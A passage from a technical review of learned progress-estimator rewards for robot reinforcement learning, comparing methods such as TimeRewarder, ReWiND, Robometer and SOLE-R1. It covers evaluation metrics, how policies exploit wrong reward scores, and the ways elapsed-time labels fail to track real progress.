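A smaller test used a cube-pushing task in another simulator, ManiSkill3. Liu and colleagues trained every reward model on the first 100 official demonstrations, then trained policies using only the learned rewards. TimeRewarder again did well. This suggests that its reward can teach a simple task by itself, but the evidence is limited to one task that requires no grasping.

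### Two failed rollouts

To see why the rewards lead to different policies, Liu and colleagues scored a successful and a failed rollout for each of two tasks. In the failed basketball rollout, the robot grasped the ball but never lifted it. In the failed window rollout, it moved as if opening the window but never touched the handle.

| Method | Ball grasped but never lifted | Window "opened" in mid-air |
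|---|---|---|
| VIP | No credit for the grasp | Score too high |
| Rank2Reward | Partial credit, clearly below success | Score too high |
| PROGRESSOR | Score levels off after the grasp | False peaks early on |
| TimeRewarder | Partial credit, clearly below success | Score rises only with real contact |

The errors would affect training differently. With VIP, a robot that learned to grasp the ball would have no incentive to keep doing so. With PROGRESSOR, it would be rewarded for grasping but have little incentive to lift. In the window task, a robot could collect reward for waving its gripper beside the handle and might then take a long time to discover that the handle matters.

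Liu and colleagues chose these two failures as representative, but two examples do not show how often each method makes such errors. The curves also show different quantities: accumulated progress for VIP and TimeRewarder, and single-step rewards for Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR.

Liu and colleagues also plotted how the networks represent the window rollouts. TimeRewarder's representation of the successful rollout moved steadily toward the goal, while its representation of the failed one drifted away from that path. VIP's representations did not clearly separate the two. The plot uses a variant of TimeRewarder that predicts time from the difference between two frames' features, so it may not show how the network used to train the policies represents these rollouts.

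### Conditions that favor TimeRewarder

The team that designed the winning method also ran the study and chose the range of starting positions. They made it much wider than Meta-World's default so that the videos would be more like real-world footage. That aim is reasonable, but the wider range removes the similarity between rollout and video that optimal transport relies on.

A wider range of starting positions may also hurt VIP and PROGRESSOR. Both received a goal image from an expert video, in which the drawer or basket may be in a different place than in the robot's rollout. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a goal image may be unsuitable. TimeRewarder avoids the problem because it compares two frames of the same rollout.

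The learning algorithm's shared settings may add to the disadvantage. They include a discount factor of 0.99, and plain optimal transport never learned basketball at that value in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. If Liu and colleagues kept this value for the transport methods, it may explain part of those methods' failure. This does not apply to ADS, which sets its own discount factor.

The weight of the success signal is also uncertain for the optimal-transport methods. The rule sets it to ten times the highest early reward, but optimal-transport rewards are never positive. Taken literally, the rule would give a weight of zero or less, which would remove the success signal or turn it into a penalty. The paper presumably adapts the rule for such rewards, but it does not explain how. It tests other weights only for TimeRewarder.

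It is also unclear whether the study ran the full versions of Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR. It describes Rank2Reward as a reward based on the order of frames and PROGRESSOR as an estimate of a frame's position between start and goal, but it doesn't mention Rank2Reward's discriminator or PROGRESSOR's push-back. Both parts correct scores during practice, and both improved results in the original papers. If the study left them out, it compared TimeRewarder with weakened versions of its two closest competing methods.

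The experiment that gave PROGRESSOR reversed examples does not establish that its structure is the main obstacle, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it is. Some of the reversed labels were far below −1, so a few extreme examples may have dominated training. Limiting the labels to the range from −1 to 1 would test the three-frame design more fairly.

Despite these problems, the evidence supports TimeRewarder's lead. TimeRewarder used more training runs than the earlier studies, and its lead held across nine tasks and several image networks. The evidence is weaker for the size of that lead, especially over methods based on optimal transport.

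### Why earlier studies ranked the methods differently

Each of the three progress-ranking studies found its own method to be the best overall.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ayalew and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World tasks | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Practice steps | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 200,000 |
| Runs per method | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Success signal | No | No | Yes |
| Measure | Return from the hand-written reward | Return and success rate | Success rate |
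| Best method | Rank2Reward on four tasks, optimal transport on two | PROGRESSOR on most | TimeRewarder on nine |

Only two tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, appear in all three studies, so many of the differences in ranking may reflect the choice of tasks. PROGRESSOR's two clearest failures in the TimeRewarder study, basketball and stick-push, were not among the six tasks that Ayalew and colleagues used.

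The studies disagree most about optimal transport. It beat Rank2Reward at pushing and at opening a door in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but did poorly in the TimeRewarder study. Differences in starting positions and in how performance was measured may explain this. For example, a robot that only copies the expert's reach toward a door handle earns partial credit from the hand-written reward but has a success rate of zero.

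Differences in the measure do not explain every disagreement between papers. In its original tests, Rank2Reward did about as well as the main adversarial baseline at opening a door, yet Ayalew and colleagues found that almost every method except PROGRESSOR failed at this task. Both groups used DrQ-v2, 1.5 million steps and the same kind of return. Ayalew and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings, which may not have suited the new setup. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, so each method has an advantage in the paper that introduces it.

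The amount of practice also matters, since GAIfO and the full version of Rank2Reward have to train a discriminator while the robot practices, and 200,000 steps give them little time to do so. However, PROGRESSOR took the lead within 150,000 steps on two tasks in its own study, so limited practice alone would not explain its weaker results later.

### Rank correlation with time

Training policies takes many runs, so researchers also test a progress estimator directly on recorded videos. The usual measure is value-order correlation (VOC), which came from the work on GVL. It uses Spearman's formula for rank correlation. For n frames without ties,

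VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a frame's place in the video and its place when we sort the frames by predicted progress. Suppose that five frames have scores of 0.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The second and third frames are in the wrong order, so Σ d² = 2 and the VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1.00 give a perfect VOC of 1, even though almost all the progress occurs in the last step.

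*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for progress estimators, notes that ranks let us compare models whose scores have different scales. Ranks also allow for tasks that advance at an uneven rate. VOC suits VIP because it uses ranks, and VIP's training does not fix the scale of its distances.

Liu and colleagues measured VOC on held-out expert videos. They tested VIP and TimeRewarder on 100 videos per task. They tested GVL, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, on five videos after showing it five others as examples.

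| Task | GVL | VIP | TimeRewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Door-open | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Drawer-open | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Window-open | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Window-close | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Stick-push | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Disassemble | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Basketball | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Lever-pull | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Plate-slide | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

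The VOC comparison leaves out Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR on the grounds that they produce rewards for single steps and have no value function. But both assign a score to each frame, which is all that VOC requires. Rank2Reward's network learns by putting frames in order, so it might have done very well.

An estimator can have a high VOC on expert videos and still misjudge a robot's practice. VIP had a VOC of 0.94 for opening a window, yet it scored the robot that opened a window in mid-air too highly. The expert videos contain no such rollout, so measuring VOC on them could not have revealed the problem.

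### A counter with a perfect score

A more basic problem with VOC is that a program can score +1 on every expert video by outputting the frame number, without using the images. The same program gives a steadily rising score to a robot that stands still.

TimeRewarder does not receive frame numbers, so it cannot count in this way. But its progress score for a whole rollout is the sum of its single-step predictions. If the network predicted 0.01 for every pair of neighboring frames, whatever they showed, the sum would only track the number of steps. Something similar may be happening in practice, because in tests by Gu and colleagues TimeRewarder had a nearly perfect VOC but detected failures no better than chance.

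*RoboValue* detects counters with a variant called Cycle-VOC, which plays the frames of a successful rollout forward and then backward while the playback time keeps increasing. A good estimator's scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. Cycle-VOC averages the correlations for the two halves. A counter's scores keep rising throughout, so it gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0. An estimator that gets +1 for the first half but whose scores stay constant in the second gets 0.5.

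This test would be relatively easy for TimeRewarder, which trains on reversed pairs of frames. Passing it would not show that the network recognizes real failures, such as a dropped ball.

VOC can also be lower for an accurate estimator than for a counter. Suppose a robot drops an object and picks it up again, and the true progress in six frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. An estimator that predicts these values exactly has a VOC of 0.54, while a counter has 1. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore calculates VOC only on successful rollouts without retries.

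### Measures that include failures

Other measures require more annotation but detect errors that VOC misses. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted progress and reference values that account for mistakes. *ProcVLM* (2026) measures how well an estimator locates the moment when a rollout goes wrong. It takes the difference between the first frame with the highest predicted progress and the moment a person marked, then divides it by the length of the rollout.

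Testing success detection requires knowing only whether each rollout succeeded. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* classifies a rollout as successful if its final score passes 0.9. ProcVLM also uses a fixed threshold, but summarizes the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for all four combinations of predicted and actual outcomes. An estimator that always predicts success therefore doesn't score higher when the test set has few failures.

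To see how these measures differ, suppose a successful rollout advances steadily from frame 0 to frame 100. A failed rollout of the same length advances at the same rate until frame 40, then gets stuck at 0.4 progress. The counter outputs the frame number divided by 100.

| Measure | Counter | Correct estimator |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, successful rollout | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle-VOC, successful rollout | 0 | 1 |
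| Mean absolute error, successful rollout | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, failed rollout | 0.18 | 0 |
| Error in locating the failure | 0.60 | 0 |
| Verdict on the failed rollout | Success | Failure |

On the successful rollout, even the error against annotated progress does not distinguish the counter from a correct estimator, so the test data matter as much as the formula. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* also measures smoothness, but this would not distinguish them either, because a counter is perfectly smooth.

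Absolute errors and thresholds also require a common scale, so VIP's distances would have to be rescaled first. The rescaling method matters because stretching each rollout's scores to run from 0 to 1 would give a failed rollout a final score of 1 if it ended at its own best point.

### From accurate scores to better policies

The success rate of a trained policy measures what users ultimately want, but it depends on much more than the reward. In the basketball task, for example, lowering the discount factor while keeping the same reward model was enough to make plain optimal transport succeed in most trials. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also list exploration, the policy's architecture, the way episodes restart and the dynamics of the environment as influences. They conclude that a better policy does not prove that the reward measures progress faithfully.

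An accurate estimator can still be too noisy or too slow to train a robot. A reward model has to score every step of practice, and large vision-language models may need to process several frames and a written instruction each time. ProcVLM therefore reports the time needed to score a rollout. Gu and colleagues found that TimeRewarder needs comparatively little computation because it encodes a single camera's view with CLIP.

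Zhang and colleagues sort current benchmarks into three groups. The first measures how faithfully a model tracks progress. It includes VOC, mean absolute error, and tests of whether a model can pick the more advanced of two states. It also includes tests of whether the score depends on the stated goal, such as the one Yang and colleagues ran on everyday videos with true and false goals. A few benchmarks check whether a model can detect scenes it cannot judge, for example because the gripper blocks the view. PROGRESSOR's predicted uncertainty would suit such a test.

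The second group tests whether scores remain reliable with new tasks, camera angles, bodies and kinds of behavior. Zhang and colleagues consider imperfect rollouts the hardest case, because real robots fail, retry and repeat steps. In successful demonstrations that advance steadily, progress and elapsed time increase together, so these demonstrations cannot show which of the two a model tracks. Liang and colleagues report that most of the models they evaluated track elapsed time when the two diverge.

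The third group measures usefulness, and each use requires something different from the scores. Choosing the best of several rollouts requires only a correct ranking, so success at it is little evidence that a score of 0.6 means the task is 60 percent complete. Reweighting recorded data, as in the real-robot tests of VIP and PROGRESSOR, requires sensible scores for recordings of mixed quality. Planning requires scores that change smoothly with small changes in the robot's actions. In online practice, the use for which TimeRewarder was built, the estimator must score the situations that the policy learns to reach, including those where the score is too high.

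## Wrong scores for situations the expert never met

Early in practice, a robot misses the handle, knocks over the cup or pushes the block too far. Expert videos show none of these mistakes. A progress estimator trained only on successes still scores them, but its training data don't determine what the scores should be.

### Many scores fit the same videos

Suppose an expert slides a block along a ruler from position 0 to the goal at position 10, at a constant speed. The progress label at position x is x/10. The three scores below match the label on every expert frame and differ only beyond the goal.

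| Score | At 5 | At 10 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/10 everywhere | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| x/10 up to the goal, then constant | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 minus a tenth of the distance to the goal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only the last score penalizes an overshoot. More videos of the same task would not help the estimator learn that score, because the expert always stops at 10. If the estimator learns x/10, a robot that pushes the block to 15 collects 1.5 in difference rewards, while one that stops at the goal collects 1.0. Level rewards also favor the overshoot, giving 1.5 per step at 15 and 1.0 per step at the goal.

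A large enough success signal can reverse this preference. If a block at rest on the goal earns a bonus of w, stopping there is worth 1 + w in difference rewards, compared with 1.5 for pushing the block to 15, so w must be above 0.5. If the ruler allows a push to 30, w must be above 2. The robot also has to stop on the goal by chance before it can learn about the bonus. Capping the estimator's output at 1 would not solve the problem, because 10 and 15 would then score the same and the robot would have no reason to stop at 10.

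The same argument applies to images. If a score fits the expert's frames, adding any function that is zero on those frames gives another score that fits equally well and can have any value elsewhere. The network's design and pretraining, not the expert videos, make some of these scores more likely than others.

### How practice finds the errors

A score that is too high does harm only if the robot reaches the situation that receives it. Reinforcement learning makes a robot repeat whatever earned a high reward, so practice steers the robot toward situations that are scored too high.

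Suppose every failed behavior gets the robot halfway through a task, so its true progress is 0.5. The estimator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its scores for failures are right on average, but a policy that keeps the highest-scoring behavior tends to keep one whose score is too high.

| Failed behaviors tried | Expected highest score |
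|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 |

After 100 tries, the highest-scoring failure gets the same score as a completed task. A more thorough search finds a larger error in the same estimator, so a better learning algorithm can produce a worse policy. On the ruler, a weak algorithm that moves the block only to 8 leaves it closer to the goal than a strong one that moves it to 15.

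*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy update that raises the expected return under the training reward but lowers it under the intended reward. In the ruler example, updates that bring the block closer to 10 raise both returns, while updates that push it further past 10 are reward hacking. Similarly, in VIP's planning tests, more planning often lowered the success rates of the other embeddings.

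Human judges make exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips and a learning algorithm inferred the reward from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the judges could see.

Errors are common in current estimators even before a policy is trained to maximize their rewards. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three estimators with people's ratings of real-robot rollouts. For picking and placing objects, the estimators agreed with people about which of two rollouts was better 72 to 77 percent of the time. For using tools, agreement was 52 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. In a separate example, a robot had to put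 down a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three estimators still gave it high rewards. The rated rollouts came from policies that had not been trained on these estimators, and such training could make the disagreement worse.

### What can stand in for the missing failures

Expert videos lack failures, so an estimator needs a substitute for them. The methods covered so far use the robot's own rollouts or reversed pairs of expert frames. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays parts of expert videos backwards, and *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds recordings of real failures. The last column of the table shows how each substitute affects the overshoot to 15.

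| Substitute | What it assumes | What it misses | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, through a discriminator | Behavior unlike the expert's is worse | Good behavior that looks different, and errors the robot has not reached yet | Penalty after the robot overshoots |
| Rollouts, through push-back | Expert videos keep good scores high | The difference between successful and failed rollouts | Score falls over several updates |
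| Reversed frame pairs | Losing progress looks like the task in reverse | Scenes that are not in the expert videos | No correction |
| Rewound video segments | A failure retraces the steps of a success | Spills, drops and unfamiliar scenes | No correction |
| Recorded failures | New failures resemble recorded ones | Rare failures and those specific to one task | Correction if a recording shows an overshoot |

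Rollouts are useful because they come from the states the current policy visits, which is where exploitable errors matter. But the correction comes late, as in Rank2Reward's maze, and both the discriminator and push-back also penalize successful rollouts.

In the ruler example, push-back works only if the expert videos keep the score at the goal high. If they do, the goal's score settles at about 0.91, while five full updates lower the score at 15, past the goal, from 1.5 to 0.89. If the network can distinguish the robot's frames from the expert's, both scores fall by 10 percent per update, so 15 still scores 50 percent higher than the goal no matter how many times push-back runs.

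Reversed frame pairs are available before practice starts. They show that moving the block from 10 back to 5 loses progress, but they never show the block at 15. They may even strengthen the wrong rule that moving right is good and moving left is bad, since every training pair is consistent with it.

### Rewinding part of an expert video (ReWiND)

TimeRewarder's network receives two frames, so it cannot use what happened before them. ReWiND's estimator receives all the frames so far and a written instruction. It learns to output t/T at frame t of a T-frame video that matches the instruction, and zero at every frame of a video of a different task.

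To imitate a failure, the training procedure plays a video forward to a random frame i and then backwards for k frames. With a 100-frame video of picking up a cup, i = 60 and k = 20, the progress labels rise from 0.01 to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The result looks like a robot grasping the cup and then losing it.

Rewinding also makes it harder for the estimator to match its labels by counting frames, because the labels no longer always rise with time. To discourage frame counting further, ReWiND gives the network the position of only the first frame in the sequence.

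Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the estimator on 17 Meta-World tasks it had not trained on. For each task, they collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts from a policy at different stages of its training. They then scored how well the estimator ranked the three groups, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Version | Order of frames in successful videos | Ranking of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
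| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With the position of every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without demonstrations from Meta-World | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Rewinding clearly helped the estimator recognize failures. Giving it every frame's position made it better at ordering the frames of successful videos but worse at ranking rollouts, so choosing a design by the usual test on successes would have led to the wrong one. The version without Meta-World demonstrations was trained only on Open-X, a large collection of recordings from many robots. It could still order the frames of a successful video but hardly distinguished success from failure.

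To test the reward, Zhang, Luo and colleagues first trained a policy on five demonstrations, with actions, for each of 20 tasks, then let it practice eight new Meta-World tasks for 100,000 steps. With ReWiND, the policy reached a success rate of 79 percent, about twice that of the best competing reward. With the success signal alone, its success rate stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent, while the competing reward raised it from 8 to 10 percent.

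These results do not show how much rewinding contributed, because the ablations measured only scores on recorded videos and the competing reward differed in other ways. ReWiND also relied on a person to signal success, because its scores covered different ranges on different new tasks and no fixed threshold could detect success automatically. ReWiND rewards the current level of progress at each step and ends a rollout at success, so the success bonus has to exceed the reward a robot could collect by hovering near the goal.

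A rewound video can show something physically impossible, such as nuts that were poured onto a plate flying back into the cup. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that such sequences should do no harm, because the robot will never encounter them. This is reasonable, but impossible sequences also teach the estimator little about real mistakes. In their survey, Zhang, Wu and colleagues write that implausible synthetic failures can introduce artifacts that a policy may exploit.

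Tian and colleagues report that ReWiND's score kept rising when a real robot pouring nuts spilled some beside the plate. In their view, altered videos of successes cannot represent the mistakes a policy makes when reacting to its own earlier errors. However, their version of ReWiND was trained only on Open-X, and ReWiND's own ablation shows that this can badly affect its scores for failures.

### Learning from recorded failures (Robometer)

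Real failures are harder to label than rewound videos. If a robot grasps a marker, drops it and tries again, its progress at each frame is a matter of judgment. Robometer avoids this problem by learning from comparisons. A failed rollout needs no progress labels as long as the training data include a more successful rollout of the same task.

Its training data consist of more than a million trajectories, or recorded attempts, from 21 robot embodiments, along with human videos. The failures come from policies running on their own and from collections made for failure detection. Robometer starts from a pretrained vision-language model with about four billion parameters and trains it on three predictions:

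- The progress at each frame, with t/T as the label for successful demonstrations. Like TimeRewarder, it spreads this label over neighboring bins.
- Whether the task is complete at each frame.
- Which of two videos better completes the written instruction.

Each comparison pairs a good attempt at a task with a bad one, a video of one task with a video of another, or an expert video with a rewound version of it. Every video has eight frames, so the model cannot use length to judge quality.

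The network outputs the comparison separately from the progress score, so the comparisons affect progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. No part of the loss directly requires an unlabeled failure to get a lower progress score than a success.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether this works by adding the comparisons and the failures one at a time. In the first experiment, they trained models on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, then added 1,929 failures. They tested these models on other LIBERO tasks. In the second experiment, they trained on the full collection and tested on 976 new trajectories from three institutions.

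The ranking columns below give Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a value of 0.64 means 82 percent of pairs are in the right order. The VOC columns use ordinary correlation with time instead of rank correlation.

| Training | LIBERO: VOC | LIBERO: ranking | New scenes: VOC | New scenes: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
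| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons and recorded failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

In the new scenes, VOC barely changed while the ranking score doubled. More than two-thirds of that improvement came from comparisons that used no recorded failures. In LIBERO, the recorded failures contributed more than the comparisons. One likely reason is that the training and test failures came from the same simulator, so they looked more alike. Adding failures also doubled the LIBERO training data, which may explain some of the gain.

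Failure data alone were not enough. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, the ranking score in new scenes was 0.01, no better than chance.

Policy training improved along with the rankings. On two LIBERO tasks, policies learned faster with the full Robometer reward than with either reduced version, and two to four times as fast as with the success signal alone. The researchers chose tasks that a robot can eventually learn from the success signal, so this test measures learning speed rather than whether Robometer makes a hard task learnable.

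On a real arm, Robometer improved π0, a pretrained policy that follows written instructions, by providing both the reward and the decision to end a rollout. Success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20 to 85 percent in about 45 minutes. With RoboReward, another reward model built on a vision-language model, success reached 55 percent. RoboReward often gave full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the rollout early and reinforced the mistake.

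Tian and colleagues found that giving GVL's vision-language model examples of real failures before it scored new rollouts can help, even without retraining. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but adding images raised the model's agreement with people by about 8 percent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10 percent only when the examples included a score for every moment of the failure. The examples came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so these gains are weak evidence that the method would help on new tasks.

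### Withholding reward when the match is poor

Robometer did less well in a later test by another group. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve π0 on a different, two-armed robot. The table shows successes in 30 attempts, before training and after 90 practice rollouts.

| Task | Before training | Success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
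| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, Robometer's reward worked less well than the plain success signal after 30, 60 and 90 rollouts. A detailed reward can therefore hinder a robot's learning when its scores are wrong, even if the estimator was trained on many real failures.

RARM, the researchers' own method, does not use examples of failure. It compares the robot's last five frames with every five-frame clip of a single expert video and takes the position of the best match as the current progress. The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and the matched position is further along than any before. RARM sets the required strength by comparing the expert video with itself. On the ruler, a block at 15 should match no part of the expert video well, so pushing it there should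 earn nothing.

RARM's threshold had a large effect on the rewards for two cloth-folding rollouts, one successful and one failed. Yang, Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to several estimators, rewarding only new highs in progress. The failed rollout received 88 percent as much reward as the successful one with Robometer, 82 percent with VIP and 50 percent with RARM. Without the threshold, RARM's figure rose to 189 percent.

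This approach assumes that failures look different from the expert video. It should work for a dropped cloth but may not for a gripper that slides past a window handle without touching it. Tian and colleagues raise a related objection to relying on a model's uncertainty, arguing that without recorded failures, it is very hard to estimate how often a model will mistake a failure for progress. In RARM's case, the expert video only shows how strong a correct match is, so it can't be used to tell how strong a false match can be.

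### A learned reward with no success signal (SOLE-R1)

Many of the experiments above included a success signal, which limits the damage from wrong scores. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies without a success signal or demonstrations. The policies began with random actions and learned only from a video model's scores. The study covered 40 tasks in four groups of simulated environments and on a real Franka arm.

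SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model that writes a short explanation of what has changed since the last step, then gives a progress score. The reward is a level reward based on that score. For training, the researchers inserted random actions into simulated expert demonstrations. Some of these attempts failed and others recovered, and the simulator supplied the exact distances for calculating progress. They couldn't do this with real videos, so they reversed parts of those videos instead, much as ReWiND does.

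Policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1's reward, on seven with GPT-5 as the reward model, and on five with Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no successes outside Meta-World. The real-robot tasks included picking up a can and opening a drawer, with at most two hours of practice under SOLE-R1. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run, and an attempt counted as successful if the robot met the goal even briefly.

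Schroeder and colleagues looked for reward exploitation by comparing each model's reported progress with the true result. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly because policies learned to earn high scores without doing the task, even though these general-purpose models are much larger and more capable overall than SOLE-R1. The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts from simulation and the real robot and sorted the errors by main cause.

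| Main cause of error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reported where there was none | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Brief contact or change missed | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| State of the object unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Scene merely resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Some policies exploited GPT-5 and Gemini much as the robot had exploited its human judges in 2017. When the gripper hid an object from the camera, the models sometimes counted this as lifting, so a policy could earn reward by blocking the view.

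Schroeder and colleagues ran an ablation to test whether reversed videos can replace real mistakes. They removed the attempts with random actions from the training data but kept the reversed videos, and reward exploitation increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near an object or line up with it, and the model scored this as progress. Random actions also imitate a policy's mistakes imperfectly, but they show what happens when a gripper closes beside an object instead of around it.

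SOLE-R1's failures usually had a different cause. Its scores often stayed low and flat, so the robot got too little guidance to learn. When the model could not determine whether the gripper held an object, it tended to give a low score. This made false successes less likely, but it also withheld reward for near misses that the robot could have learned from.

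## When elapsed time is not progress

A progress estimator can learn wrong scores even for the expert's own frames, because its labels are based on elapsed time. Such labels work well only if the expert progresses steadily and each image shows which stage the task has reached. Real recordings do not always meet these conditions. Two stages can look almost alike, and a cyclic motion, such as walking or stirring, can repeat the same images many times. The expert can also pause or work at an uneven speed. If the expert makes a mistake and recovers, part of a successful recording shows the task going backwards.

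### One image at two stages

Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a drawer and puts an object away. Its camera records the images A, B, C, D, B and E. Image B appears when the hand reaches for the drawer, 4 steps before the end, and again when the hand withdraws, 1 step before the end. A model that receives only image B cannot distinguish the two moments, so its best estimate is the average, 2.5 steps.

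The table shows how this affects a difference reward, measured in steps.

| Image | True steps left | Learned steps left | Reward for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, start | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B, hand reaches for the drawer | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B, hand withdraws | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| E, goal | 0 | 0 | |

A robot that copies the expert perfectly still receives a total reward of 5, but it loses reward on two correct steps. After reaching for the drawer, it has to lose 0.5 before it can gain more.

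Scoring pairs of frames does not avoid the problem. TimeRewarder trains on pairs in which C comes one step after the first B and pairs in which C comes two steps before the second B. Given how often it samples each gap, the best-fitting score for moving from B to C is about −0.15 steps, although the true value is 1.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TimeRewarder has trouble with frequent back-and-forth motions. They suggest giving the network a window of recent frames instead of a single one. In the drawer task, one extra frame would be enough, because the frame before B is A the first time and D the second. If the robot waited at the drawer for five seconds, the window would have to be longer than the wait.

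### Cyclic motion and predictions with one peak

PROGRESSOR predicts progress as a bell curve, which has only one peak. Suppose an image occurs equally often at 20 and 80 percent of a task, and nowhere else. A correct prediction would peak at both points, but the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 50 percent, where the image never occurs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

PROGRESSOR's reward penalizes uncertainty, so the ambiguous image gets a reward of 0.41, while an image that clearly belongs at a progress of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.02, gets 1.20. The reward therefore steers the robot away from a state it has to pass through.

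Ayalew and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for tasks with cyclic observations, such as those in the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies walk and run. In a recording of ten equal strides, each pose appears ten times, and its labels average 0.45 if it starts a stride and almost 0.55 if it ends one. A difference reward would total about 0.10 over each stride and then be about −0.10 at the start of the next, so the robot would gain nothing by continuing to walk.

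Ayalew and colleagues suggest predicting a distribution with several peaks instead of one. The model could then represent "early or late", but a walking pose would have ten equal peaks, and choosing among them would still require counting strides. Walking also has no finished state, so progress toward a goal is a poor measure of it.

### Pauses and uneven speed

Suppose an expert is halfway through a task at frame 50 of a 100-frame video, so the label for that moment is 0.50. If the expert pauses for 50 frames before the midpoint, the same moment comes at frame 100 of 150, and its label becomes 0.67. An estimator trained on both videos receives two labels for the same scene, and the best single prediction is about 0.58.

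The pause also distorts the reward around it. If the pause starts at frame 25, the labels rise from 0.17 to 0.50 while nothing in the scene changes. An estimator that scores single images gives all the paused frames about 0.33, the average of their labels. Entering the paused scene earns a reward of about 0.17, as much as 25 ordinary steps, and leaving it earns the same. Together, these two transitions account for a third of the reward for the whole task.

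The distortion can be larger in long tasks. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied T-shirt folding, where the time needed to flatten the shirt depends on how it lands on the table. With labels based on time, a fully flattened shirt could have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Mistakes in successful recordings

Suppose an expert holds a bottle at frame 40 of a 100-frame video, drops it, and holds it again at frame 60. At frame 50 the bottle is on the table, but the elapsed-time label is 0.50, higher than the 0.40 at frame 40, when the bottle was in the gripper.

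TimeRewarder would learn from this part of the video to give no penalty for dropping the bottle. The drop has a label of +0.10. Played backwards, the recovery also shows a held bottle ending up on the table, but its label is −0.10, so the two labels average to zero.

How often elapsed time fails to match progress depends on who controls the robot. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* introduced ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings in which one type of robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotators marked the frames that show errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. Every recording ends in success, but 263 contain errors.

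| Recordings | Number | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, human operator | 1,953 | 18 (1%) |
| Bottles, human operator | 959 | 66 (7%) |
| Bottles, policy with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73%) |

Mistakes are therefore a minor problem in demonstrations by skilled operators, but they dominate recordings of a policy that is still learning.

### Labels tied to stages (SARM)

SARM deals with uneven speed by tying the labels to events in the task. People watch each recording and mark where its stages begin and end. SARM then calculates the average share of a recording that each stage takes up, written ᾱₖ for stage k. A frame that lies a fraction τ of the way through stage k has the label

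y = ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ · τ.

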